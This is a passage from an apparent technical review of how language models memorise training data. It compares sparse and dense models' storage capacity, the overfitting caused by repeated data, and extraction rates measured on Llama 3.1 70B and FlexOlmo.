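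### Memorised but impossible to sample

Cooper and colleagues compared four books from the training data with later books by the same authors to find out how far below the 200-book study's 0.1% the threshold could go for Llama 3.1 70B. They first removed passages that quoted older text, such as the repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books of each pair. The highest score in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten, became the threshold for the earlier one.

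| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the earlier book covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

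These thresholds are very small because a suffix's probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token, and one at 10⁻²⁷ about 0.29. No suffix in the authors' new prose exceeded these thresholds, so a passage that scores well above them needs an explanation other than predictability, and memorisation is the obvious one.

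The threshold does not give a false-positive rate, because it is the highest score in one control book, and the overlapping suffixes share most of their text, so they are not exchangeable. Another control might have scored higher. In the 200-book study, a 2025 novel by Emily Henry reached roughly 10⁻¹⁶, far above all four thresholds. The main result for *The Da Vinci Code* holds even with 10⁻¹⁶ as the threshold, since suffixes scoring above it still cover 55.6% of the book.

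No realistic number of attempts would produce a passage with a probability near these thresholds. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting a passage as "extractable memorisation" only if its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls and a fixed procedure can produce it with near certainty within a stated number of attempts. Their example allows 100,000 attempts and requires a 95% chance of success, which means a probability of at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per attempt. By that definition, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7% with up to five token edits, compared with the 68.5% that counts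 as memorised.

The new definition also helps answer the argument that a model might reproduce a passage by luck. A passage that meets the 100,000-attempt limit is at least 16 orders of magnitude more probable than the most predictable unseen passage in Dan Brown's later novel, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain.

The limit of 100,000 attempts is arbitrary, and other decoding methods can extract text that random sampling misses. Using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, beam search recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that sampling would probably not have produced within the limit. The proposed definition therefore accepts any decoding method that uses a comparable amount of compute.

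## How much sparse models can store, tested with phone books

The open models in the extraction tests so far are all dense, so those tests cannot show whether the amount a sparse model can store depends on its total or its active parameters. Web text also makes capacity hard to measure, because a model can predict some of it without memorising anything. Several groups have trained small models on invented data, such as random phone numbers, which a model can get right only by memorising. In these experiments, storage depends mostly on total parameters.

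### Memorising random labels

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) begins with two theorems about a task that requires only memory. Each of the n training examples is a sequence of random m-dimensional vectors, with a label of +1 or −1 that follows no rule. A single-layer transformer must give the correct label for every example.

For a sparse transformer with K experts that sends each token to one of them, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99% over the random examples, the task is possible with

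active parameters: Õ(n/K + Km)

total parameters: Õ(n + Km)

A dense transformer needs Ω̃(n) parameters and uses all of them for every token. Õ denotes an upper bound and Ω̃ a lower bound, both up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For a million examples with 100 coordinates each, a sparse model with 100 experts needs 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 active parameters and 1,010,000 in total, ignoring the omitted factors. The dense model needs about 1,000,000, all of them active. The sparse model therefore needs 2% as many active parameters as the dense model, but about the same number in total.

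The bound for dense models comes from counting. A million examples with binary labels can be labelled in 2^1,000,000 ways, and a model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) settings. To cover every labelling, cW must be at least a million. The same count applies to the total parameters of a sparse model, so adding experts can reduce the computation per token but not the storage needed.

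The sparse bound comes from dividing the examples among the experts. Suppose there are eight experts. The router assigns each example by the signs of its first three coordinates, which have eight possible combinations, one for each expert. Random coordinates are positive or negative with equal probability, so each expert gets about an eighth of the examples. In the larger case, each of the 100 experts gets about 10,000 examples, and with enough examples none is likely to get more than twice its share. An earlier result on small feed-forward networks shows that an expert can memorise its share with roughly one parameter per example. The router needs 100 weights for each of the 100 experts, which accounts for the other 10,000 active parameters.

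Each expert in the proof is wider than the simple count suggests, by a factor of 8 log⁴(m − log K), or roughly 3,400 here. The theorem therefore guarantees the advantage only for far more examples. It also proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that ordinary training would find them.

Real data may be harder to divide evenly among experts than random vectors. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) explain in *MoRE* that an overloaded expert receives more facts than it can memorise, while an underloaded one leaves parameters unused. On a phone-book task like the one below, they found that routers spread tokens fairly evenly by the end of training.

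### The phone-book experiment

To test trained models, Jelassi and colleagues generated phone books in which each entry pairs a unique five-letter name with a unique eight-digit number. They made books of seven sizes, from 100,000 to three million entries, and trained dense and sparse models from scratch on this data alone, for up to 15 passes.

All the models had 12 layers. The dense models came in three widths, meaning lengths of a token's hidden representation. The sparse models came in two widths, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer, and each token used two of them. After training, the researchers gave each model 1,000 names from its book and counted an answer as correct only if all eight digits matched. A model's score was the size of the largest book on which it got at least 90% right.

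The scores followed total parameters. Sparse models matched dense models with the same total, even when each token used only two of 64 experts. Jelassi and colleagues also report that a sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense one with ten times as many. That is hard to reconcile with the design they describe, in which the widest dense model has, by a rough count, only about 90 million parameters, so the trend across all the models is better evidence.

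"Matched" is also only approximate, because the tested phone books grow in steps of 20% or more, and at the small end their sizes jump from 100,000 to 500,000. A sparse model that stored a quarter less than a dense one could easily have received the same score.

The phone-book test is a form of discoverable extraction in which the name is the prefix and the number is the suffix. It needs no matched controls, because a model that had not memorised a number would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it. Few experiments on real text can so completely rule out the possibility that a model predicted the suffix without having memorised it.

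Fifteen passes may be too few to fill a model, so the scores could partly reflect how fast it learns. Wong and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 passes. They compared two kinds of sparse model with equal computation per token, one of which had a router that needed less computation, leaving room for more experts. The version with more experts memorised more entries at every size they tried. With the same number of experts, the two kinds memorised about equally once the low-computation router was large enough, so the gain came from the additional experts. These longer runs did not include dense models, so they support the view that total parameters matter but don't show that sparse models use them as efficiently as dense ones.

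### Facts from 65 billion tokens

Phone books are unlike the text a language model normally trains on, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained dense and sparse models on about 65 billion tokens of educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia. They then tested the models on five sets of factual questions. One question was which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993 (*Sunset Boulevard*). Answers earned partial credit for words that overlapped with the correct answer.

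Here too, dense and sparse models with the same total number of parameters scored about the same. In a conference poster, Jelassi and colleagues plot average scores from about 6% to 35% for models with 16 million to 2.1 billion total parameters. Some of the sparse models use only 18 million parameters per token. On common-sense and mathematics questions, sparse models did worse than dense ones of the same total size, and making a model wider helped more than adding experts.

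The factual result is weak evidence of how much verbatim text the models can store. A model can learn when *Sunset Boulevard* opened from several differently worded pages without being able to reproduce any of them. Wikipedia appeared three times in the training data, and so did the benchmarks' own training questions, which were included to make the models familiar with the format.

A test on mathematics problems comes closer to measuring memory of specific training examples. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on problems from its training data and on new problems from the same benchmarks. Above 159 million total parameters, the gap was larger for sparse models than for dense ones. Jelassi and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Mixture of Parrots*, take this as a sign that sparse models are more prone to memorising training data.

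The models made only one pass through that collection, but they saw each problem many times with different solutions. The collection's 1.8 million pairs of problems and solutions were built from the much smaller training sets of two benchmarks. The gap is also in correct answers, which a model can recall without recalling the wording of the problem or its solution.

### Memorisation and reasoning as sparsity grows

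Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, examined the contrast between facts and reasoning over a wider range of designs. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens, with each token using between 2 and 16 experts. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a token leaves unused, so two of eight is 0.75 and two of 256 is 0.992. (As the number of experts divided by the number used, those would be 4 and 128.)

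With the active parameters held constant, sparser models did better on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, at every size tested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts raised accuracy until there were around 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for this amount of data means about six billion total parameters. Adding more experts after that lowered accuracy. The decline remained when the researchers used reinforcement learning after pretraining, when they took the most common of 128 answers, and when they removed most of the GSM8K-related problems from the training data.

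Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a fixed amount of data spreads too thinly over many experts. If the router sends each token to two experts and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens when there are eight experts, but only one billion when there are 256. A billion tokens may be enough for an expert to memorise the facts in them but too few for it to learn a general method.

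The two groups disagree about whether sparsity itself helps models recall facts. Jelassi and colleagues found that sparse models answered more factual questions than dense models that predicted unseen text equally well, which suggests that the sparse design favours memorisation. Nakamura and colleagues found that TriviaQA accuracy depended on training loss and hardly on sparsity. In their models, more experts seem to help with facts only because they improve prediction overall. The groups also differ on which tests measure memorisation. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending for a short passage, as memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common sense.

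The gains on factual questions can also be modest. Wong and colleagues trained four pairs of sparse models on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. Both models in a pair used the same computation per token, but one had five to six times as many total parameters. The larger models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher on TriviaQA than the smaller ones, which scored about 16 to 22. In the pair with the most parameters, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

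### Bits per parameter

A phone-book score depends on the length of the numbers and the 90% threshold, so bits are easier to compare. A random eight-digit number contains log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6, bits, so three million of them contain about 80 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies. Each gives a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work, and the facts apart from the name come to 47.6 bits. The researchers looked only at the model's predictions of the facts, ignored the surrounding wording, and calculated

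capacity ratio = bits of fact the model has learned / total parameters

Dense models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure hardly changed with the model's depth or width.

For the sparse version, they replaced each feed-forward block with 32 smaller experts and sent each token to one. A layer of width d then has 4d² parameters in attention and 64d² in experts, but a token uses only 2d² of the latter:

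total ÷ active = (4d² + 64d²) / (4d² + 2d²) ≈ 11.3

The capacity ratio fell by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 presentations and 1.5 with 100, compared with about 11 if storage had depended on active parameters. These sparse models therefore stored as much as dense models with about 77% or 67% of their total parameters. If the same held for OLMoE, its 6.9 billion parameters would store about as much as 4.6 to 5.3 billion in a dense model. This is only a rough guide, because OLMoE uses eight experts per token instead of one and its training data is very different from a set of biographies.

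Morris and colleagues measured how much dense models can store by training them on random tokens, all of which count towards the total. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They then calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the sequences using the trained model's predictions, and counted the bits saved as the amount the model had stored. As the dataset grew, this amount rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

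| Study | Stored material | Model | Times seen | Bits per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | Dense | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | Sparse, 32 experts | 1,000 | about 1.5 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | Dense | 100 | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts | Sparse, 32 experts | 100 | about 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Dense | Varied with dataset size | about 3.6 |

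The figures of 2 and 3.6 could both be right, because a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which take up capacity but do not count as facts. Morris and colleagues did not test sparse models, so multiplying 3.6 by a sparse model's total parameters would give only a guess at its capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward blocks from dense models. With 100 presentations, the capacity ratio fell by a factor of more than 1.5, but with 1,000 it stayed about the same, so attention can store facts too. This weakens the view that a model keeps its memories in the feed-forward blocks, though in models like OLMoE and Mixtral the experts hold most of the parameters.

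There is also a little evidence from finished models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examines whether small models can still define rare words after their weights are heavily compressed. It reports that two sparse models held up well, and attributes this to their stored rather than active parameters. Two models are too few to rule out other explanations.

### From capacity to extraction

The phone-book result supports the view that a sparse model will leak as much training text as a dense one with the same total parameters, but only for one kind of data. The names and numbers resemble the contact details that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, and the sparse models reproduced them exactly. However, these models were trained only on phone books, several times over, and did not have to learn grammar or general knowledge with the same parameters.

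A model that gives each token of ordinary prose a probability of 0.3 needs about 1.7 extra bits per token to reproduce the prose exactly. A novel of 100,000 tokens would then take about 174,000 bits, or 87,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Almost any modern model therefore has room for thousands of novels, if it stores little else. But training sets are much larger than that. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about a thousandth of that text verbatim, assuming the same 1.7 bits per token. Capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total, but does not determine which passages it memorises, or whether it uses the space for passages at all.

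How much a model stores depends strongly on how often facts are repeated in training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that appeared 100 times with seven times as much text about other people, most of whom appeared only once. The dense models learned almost nothing about those other people, and their capacity for the repeated biographies fell 20-fold. When the extra text instead repeated facts about a small group of people many times, capacity for the other biographies did not fall. Much of the web appears in training only once or a few times, whereas the capacity figures come from facts presented 100 or 1,000 times. The researchers did not repeat this test with sparse models, whose experts each process only part of the data.

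A model can also store enough about a passage for it to be identified as training data, but not enough to reproduce it. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests on real text, membership inference identified training passages with a score of 0.97 out of 1, while discoverable extraction recovered none of them.

Conversely, a model can memorise wording without learning to use the facts in it. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person only one fixed biography, dense models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. Their earlier work showed that models trained this way can complete the biographies but answer almost no questions about them, even after further training on similar questions. Training on varied wordings of each biography made the facts usable. A TriviaQA score, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has memorised text verbatim.

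Jha and colleagues found that sparse models overfit more to repeated data, which gives some reason to expect more copying of repeated text. Jelassi and colleagues' models were well suited to a first check because the dense and sparse versions were trained on the same mixture, including three passes over Wikipedia. They tested whether the models could answer questions about Wikipedia's contents, but not whether they could continue its articles word for word.

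## Sparse models and repeated training data

Developers often train on the same text several times, because good text is scarce and quality filters discard most of what they collect. DCLM-Baseline, a web collection that forms part of OLMoE's training data, keeps only 2.4% of the raw tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but did not finish a single pass over its web crawl. Repetition is the main known cause of memorisation in dense models, and a sparse model has more parameters to store repeated text than a dense model that needs the same computation. In September 2026, Jha and colleagues found that sparse models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. They measured how well the models predict text but did not measure how much of it could be extracted.

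### The same computation on less text

Jha and colleagues trained dense and sparse models from scratch with 80 million, 200 million and one billion active parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per active parameter, or 1.6, 4 and 20 billion tokens for the three sizes. In the main sparse design, each layer has 64 experts and each token uses four of them. Each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense model's feed-forward block, so both kinds of model do the same amount of computation per token. The smallest model with this design has 244 million total parameters and the largest has 8.5 billion. Other designs had between 8 and 128 experts.

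The repetition rate is

R = total training tokens / unique training tokens

The researchers kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique tokens, so any higher loss on unseen text is due to repetition. At R = 8, a model with 80 million active parameters trains on 0.2 billion tokens eight times instead of 1.6 billion tokens once.

In the smallest sparse models, that loss rose noticeably from four repetitions, while in dense models it rose slightly at eight and sharply only above 64. The sparse models still predicted unseen text better than the dense models up to 16 repetitions, but did worse at 32. The table gives average losses over five training runs with different starting weights, for the dense model with 80 million parameters and the 64-expert model with the same number of active parameters.

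| Loss (lower is better) | Dense, R = 1 | Dense, R = 32 | Sparse, R = 1 | Sparse, R = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| Unseen web text (Common Crawl) | 4.92 | 5.29 | 4.61 | 6.05 |
| Average of 11 unseen collections | 4.81 | 5.48 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

The averages in the last row varied by only about 0.01 to 0.05 between runs, so chance cannot explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared when the researchers trained models on web text, code, academic papers or Wikipedia alone.

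With even more repetition, training loss approached zero. It fell below 0.01 at 512 repetitions in the dense model with 80 million parameters, and at 160 in the one with 200 million. Loss on unseen text rose with repetition up to a point, then fell.

### Total parameters and unique tokens

The harm from repetition depended on total parameters. Jha and colleagues raised the total in two ways, by adding experts and by making them larger, and both made repetition more harmful. Repetition harmed the dense model with 194 million parameters about as much as it harmed sparse models of similar total size. The dense model's curve lay between those of two sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although each of these uses only 82 million per token.

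Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, had reached the same conclusion with T5, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. Their main tests trained on about 134 million tokens 256 times. To separate the effect of parameters from that of computation, they first shared weights between layers, which halved the parameters without changing the computation, and repetition harmed the model less. They also ran the same layers two or four times, which added computation without adding parameters, and the harm did not clearly increase. A sparse model with 701 million parameters and a dense one with 784 million overfitted almost identically, although the sparse model needed only 39% of the computation.

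Jha and colleagues describe this as a study of a single sparse design, but in an appendix they also compare 4, 16 and 64 experts and find more degradation with more experts. Sparse models matched dense ones less closely at high sparsity. A 64-expert model did not perfectly predict the behaviour of a much larger dense one, perhaps because some of its parameters had received too little training.

Work on dense models offers another check. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with a model trained on fresh text for equally long. The extra loss from repetition closely followed

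extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × total parameters / unique tokens

The 64-expert model in the table has 3.0 times as many total parameters as the dense one. The formula predicts that its loss will rise 3.2 times as much if total parameters count, and by the same amount if only active parameters count. The measured rises are 1.86 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.8. This evidence that total parameters count is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models at twice the largest repetition rate Chai and Xiong used to fit the formula. Both predicted rises are also several times too large.

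The studies disagree about how much dataset size matters. When Jha and colleagues trained their smallest models on four times as many tokens, the effect of a given repetition rate hardly changed. By Chai and Xiong's formula, it should have fallen by a factor of more than four. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that the penalty shrinks as unique tokens per parameter increase. Xue and colleagues found that the degradation from repeating text 256 times disappeared when they used four times as much text. Wei and colleagues, who measured memorisation itself, found that a given number of copies had less effect in a larger training set.

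Most of the evidence therefore suggests that more unique data helps, and it is unclear why the sparse study did not find this. Developers train released models on far more tokens per parameter than these experiments used. If the dense results carry over to sparse models, repeating a very large corpus four times may do little harm. But if only total parameters and the repetition rate matter, the largest sparse models are most at risk.

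*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse models go on benefiting from repeated data for longer than dense ones. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but the paper uses "sparse" to mean that some individual weights are set to zero, with the choice of weights changing during training. Its models have no experts or routers. Each sparse model has as many non-zero weights as the dense model it is compared with, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has many more. The result is therefore compatible with the view that stored parameters drive overfitting.

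### What each expert sees

Jha and colleagues suspect that each expert overfits because it trains on a small part of the data and keeps getting the same part. If a layer has N experts and uses k for each token, an expert sees on average

unique tokens per expert = unique tokens × k/N

A training run of 1.6 billion tokens that repeats its data eight times has 200 million unique tokens. When each token uses four of 64 experts, an expert processes an average of 12.5 million unique tokens, eight times each. The feed-forward block of a dense model would process all 200 million, also eight times each. Each expert in this design is a quarter as wide as the dense block, so it processes a quarter as many unique tokens per parameter, rather than a sixteenth.

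This calculation assumes that a token goes to the same experts on every pass. If the router chose experts at random each time, an expert would still process 100 million tokens in total, but about 81 million of them would be distinct, and it would process nearly all of those only once or twice. Fixed routing therefore concentrates repetition much more than random routing does.

The routes become fixed early in training. Jha and colleagues ran 16,384 tokens of unseen web text through checkpoints saved every 200 training steps, and recorded which expert the router ranked first for each token. At the first checkpoint, about 2% of tokens had the same top-ranked expert as at the previous one, which is close to chance. That share reached 60% at the next checkpoint, stayed above 90% for the second half of training and ended above 95%. The routes settled even when each training token appeared only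 once. Repeating the data up to about 32 times fixed them slightly more, but beyond that the router seemed to become less stable.

Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints could overstate how fixed the routes are, because small changes can accumulate and because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes weights change less per step. Comparing each checkpoint with the finished model avoids both problems. Muennighoff and colleagues did this for OLMoE and found that up to about 60% of its choices of eight experts matched the final ones after 1% of pretraining, against 12.5% by chance, and up to about 80% matched after 40%. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a study of another open family of sparse models, reports more than 70% agreement in most layers by the middle of training. These figures are lower than those for neighbouring checkpoints but still support the idea that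 an expert receives much the same kind of text for most of its training.

Two experts could receive different tokens and still learn similar functions, so fixed routes alone do not make experts different from one another. To check for this, Jha and colleagues took a trained model, set each expert's weights to zero in turn, left the router unchanged, and measured how much the loss on unseen text rose. A large increase means that the other experts cannot make up for the missing one. Training for 32 passes over the data instead of one multiplied the median increase by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. Repetition therefore made the experts less interchangeable, especially in the models with 128.

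The knockout test used unseen text, so it cannot show whether an expert holds particular training passages. A more direct test would be to remove an expert and check whether the model can still complete training passages whose tokens were routed to that expert.

### Dropout and output masking

If over-specialised experts cause overfitting, methods that stop the model from relying on any single expert should reduce it. Jha and colleagues tried seven methods.

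| Method | What it does during training | Effect at high repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Sets random elements of each sub-layer's output to zero | Much less overfitting |
| Feed-forward output masking | Removes the whole feed-forward or expert-layer output for random tokens | Much less overfitting |
| Expert dropout | Sets random elements inside the experts to zero | Much less overfitting |
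| Expert output masking | Removes the output of individual experts for random tokens | Much less overfitting |
| Weight decay, 0.05 to 0.4 | Shrinks all weights towards zero | No clear effect |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the size of each update | No clear effect |
| Router jitter | Adds noise to the router's input | No clear effect |

With strong masking, sparse models could again outperform dense ones even at 64 repetitions. However, high dropout makes models worse when there is little repetition. Masking the feed-forward output does less harm in that case and works about as well under heavy repetition. None of the methods fully compensated for a lack of unique text.

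Xue and colleagues had also found that dropout partly offset the harm from repeated data. Repetition lowered one dense T5 model's accuracy at filling in missing text from 64.5% to 61.7%, and dropout raised it to 62.9%. On fresh data, the same dropout lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.6%.

Stronger weight decay may be worth testing on sparse models. Jha and colleagues tried values only up to 0.4. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty in dense models by about 70%, though it made models trained for a single pass worse.

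Dropout apparently does not work by loosening the routes so that each expert sees a wider range of tokens. Jha and colleagues conclude that dropout does not affect the fixing of routes, and they report in a figure caption that routes become more stable as dropout increases. Elsewhere they write that dropout makes routes less fixed at 64 repetitions, but this is probably a slip, since the surrounding argument depends on the opposite.

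Dropout does reduce the knockout cost at every repetition rate. Because parts of the output are missing at random during training, the model does better if several experts learn overlapping versions of a useful feature. Jha and colleagues infer that overfitting comes mainly from what the experts learn, not from the routing. Fixed routes may still contribute by sending an expert the same tokens on every pass, while dropout limits how specialised that expert becomes. The failure of router jitter fits this explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had measured how many routes the noise changed.

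### Repeated text mixed with fresh text

Real training sets rarely repeat everything equally. Jha and colleagues therefore combined web text that appeared once with code or academic papers that appeared up to 32 times. In one mix, where code made up half of the training tokens counting repeats, a model with 80 million active parameters trained once on 0.8 billion tokens of web text and eight times on 0.1 billion tokens of code.

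Adding fresh web text did not reduce the harm from repeating code, as loss on unseen code rose in much the same way whether code made up a tenth of the training tokens or all of them. When academic papers were repeated, loss on unseen papers rose much less if papers were a small part of the mix. Loss on web text rose only when the repeated material made up at least half of the training tokens. The researchers suggest that fresh text helps more when it resembles the repeated text, and that web pages resemble academic papers more than they resemble code. But the comparison covers only two kinds of repeated text, so other differences between code and academic writing could explain the result.

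*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that close similarity is not essential. In more than 2,000 training runs on dense models, the researchers mixed a small amount of text in one language or subject with plenty of general text. When they mixed German with English, the German text could usefully appear 15 to 20 times, compared with the common rule of thumb of about four passes for a whole corpus. They counted a repetition as useful if it lowered the loss on unseen German text. Jha and colleagues used a stricter standard, comparing repeated code with the same amount of fresh code, so the two results do not directly conflict.

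In both studies, an entire subset of the data repeats at the same rate, whereas web duplicates are scattered and much less regular. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, came closer to web duplication in dense models by taking 10% of the training tokens from a small pool of repeated documents and scattering the copies among fresh ones. Loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of copies. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 155 copies of a 4.5-million-token pool, which left it no better than a model trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the computation. For a 34-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 1,400 copies of a much smaller pool.

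The number of copies that did the most harm fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If sparse models follow the same formula, with size measured by total parameters, harm would peak at about 205 copies for the 64-expert model in the table above, compared with about 590 for the dense one. If active parameters matter instead, harm should peak at the same number of copies in both models. Chudnovsky and colleagues did not train sparse models, so this is only a prediction, but testing it would take fairly little compute.

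Scattered duplicates could affect experts differently from repeated corpora. Once the router's choices have stabilised, it should send two copies of a passage in the same context to nearly all the same experts. Everything else those experts process also repeats in the whole-corpus experiments, but most of it is new when duplicates are scattered. The contrast between code and academic papers leaves it unclear how much the new data would help.

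Documents that match only in meaning also survive deduplication. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, searched about 190 million documents from a deduplicated web collection. As they enlarged the sample, the number of documents with a close match in meaning grew faster than expected from the trend in small samples. They also found that training on a document and training on its translation change the weights more similarly in more capable models. A translation could help a model learn facts as another copy would, but it would do less to teach the model the original's exact wording.

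### From overfitting to extraction

The losses in the table give only a rough indication of memorisation, because Jha and colleagues did not prompt their models with training passages and count how many they completed. At one pass, training text had a loss 0.35 lower than unseen web text in both the dense and the sparse model, presumably because it was easier to predict. At 32 passes, the gap was 1.02 for the dense model and 2.88 for the sparse one. After subtracting the original 0.35, these gaps correspond to each training token being about twice as probable as a comparable unseen one in the dense model, and about 12.5 times as probable in the sparse model. Unseen web text is only a crude control, but the difference between the two models is large.

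That is memorisation in the statistical sense, but an attacker would recover very little from an average passage. A training loss of 3.17 means that the sparse model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 4%. At that rate, the model would generate a given 50-token suffix correctly with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹. Some passages could be far more probable than the average.

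At 512 repetitions, the dense model's training loss is below 0.01, which means a probability above 99% per token. That is enough to reproduce a typical 50-token suffix in more than 60% of attempts. Between 32 and 512 repetitions, the dense model therefore goes from reproducing almost none of an average passage to reproducing most of its training set. The sparse model's lower training loss at 32 repetitions suggests that it would reach this point after fewer repetitions, but only an extraction test could confirm this.

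Loss on unseen text is a poor substitute for an extraction test because it improves again at very high repetition rates, where training loss approaches zero and copying should be easiest. Dropout could also restore performance on unseen text without removing every memorised passage, so that improvement would not show that dropout prevents extraction.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) illustrates the kind of measurement that is missing. It compares a model trained only to continue text with one also trained to fill gaps, and tests both on passages from Project Gutenberg books grouped by how often they appeared in training. The continuation-only model reproduced more passages overall, but the other model reproduced more of those that had appeared most often. Benchmark scores would not have revealed these differences, since the two models performed almost identically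 on eight standard benchmarks.

A similar comparison between dense and sparse models may now be possible at a realistic scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open family in which four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The family includes a sparse model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters, and dense models of 3.7 billion and 32 billion. All three trained for the same number of steps, which suggests they are among those four. If so, researchers could give them the same training passages and see whether the sparse model reproduces about as many as the small dense model or the large one.

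## Extraction measured on two sparse systems, FlexOlmo and Gemini

Few published extraction rates come from models known to be sparse. One set covers FlexOlmo, a model whose development was led by the Allen Institute for AI and whose experts can come from separate organisations. Another comes from Google's audits of its Gemini models. The sparse models reproduced little of their training text in both cases, but neither set of tests included a comparison with an otherwise identical dense model.

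### Experts from separate data owners

A hospital or a publisher may want a model to learn from its documents without giving anyone else a copy. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, propose a way to do this:

1. The developers train an ordinary dense model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second feed-forward block to every layer, identical at first to the public one. This makes a small sparse model with two experts.
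3. The owner trains only the new blocks, and the part of the router that scores them, on 50 billion tokens of private text. Everything else stays frozen, including attention.
4. The owners hand over their trained blocks but not their documents, and the developers assemble the blocks into one model.

The new experts stay compatible because each one is trained alongside the same frozen public expert. The developers can also tune the finished router on public text that resembles the owners' data.

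The full model has a public expert and seven others trained on separate datasets of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues assembled these datasets to stand in for private ones. The model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token, because four of the eight experts process it. FlexOlmo is only mildly sparse, since its sparsity of 1.85 is about half that of Mixtral.

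### The test on mathematics documents

The documents stay with their owner, but the expert's weights are shared and may have memorised some of the text. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and prompted several models with 32 tokens from each. They drew ten continuations of 256 tokens per document and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was 90% similar to the original by edit distance. They chose mathematics because it was the smallest of the seven datasets and its expert trained on it for three passes instead of one.

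| Model | Training on the mathematics data | Documents extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | None | 0.1% (about 10) |
| Dense mathematics model | All of it | 1.6% (about 160) |
| Joined FlexOlmo model | Through one expert | 0.7% (about 70) |

To check that the test could detect memorisation, the researchers also ran it on a model they had deliberately overfitted by training it on a small dataset 100 times. The test extracted 60%.

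The public model's 0.1% is a useful baseline because it comes from the same documents, which avoids the need to find similar unseen texts. When Shi and colleagues read these completions, they found prefixes with only one likely continuation. The baseline may still be too low for the other two models, since training on mathematics also makes a model better at predicting unseen mathematics. Testing on held-out documents from the same sources would have measured any shortfall.

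After subtracting the baseline, the extraction rate falls from 1.5% in the dense model to 0.6% in the joined one. These figures are based on about 160 and 70 documents respectively, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

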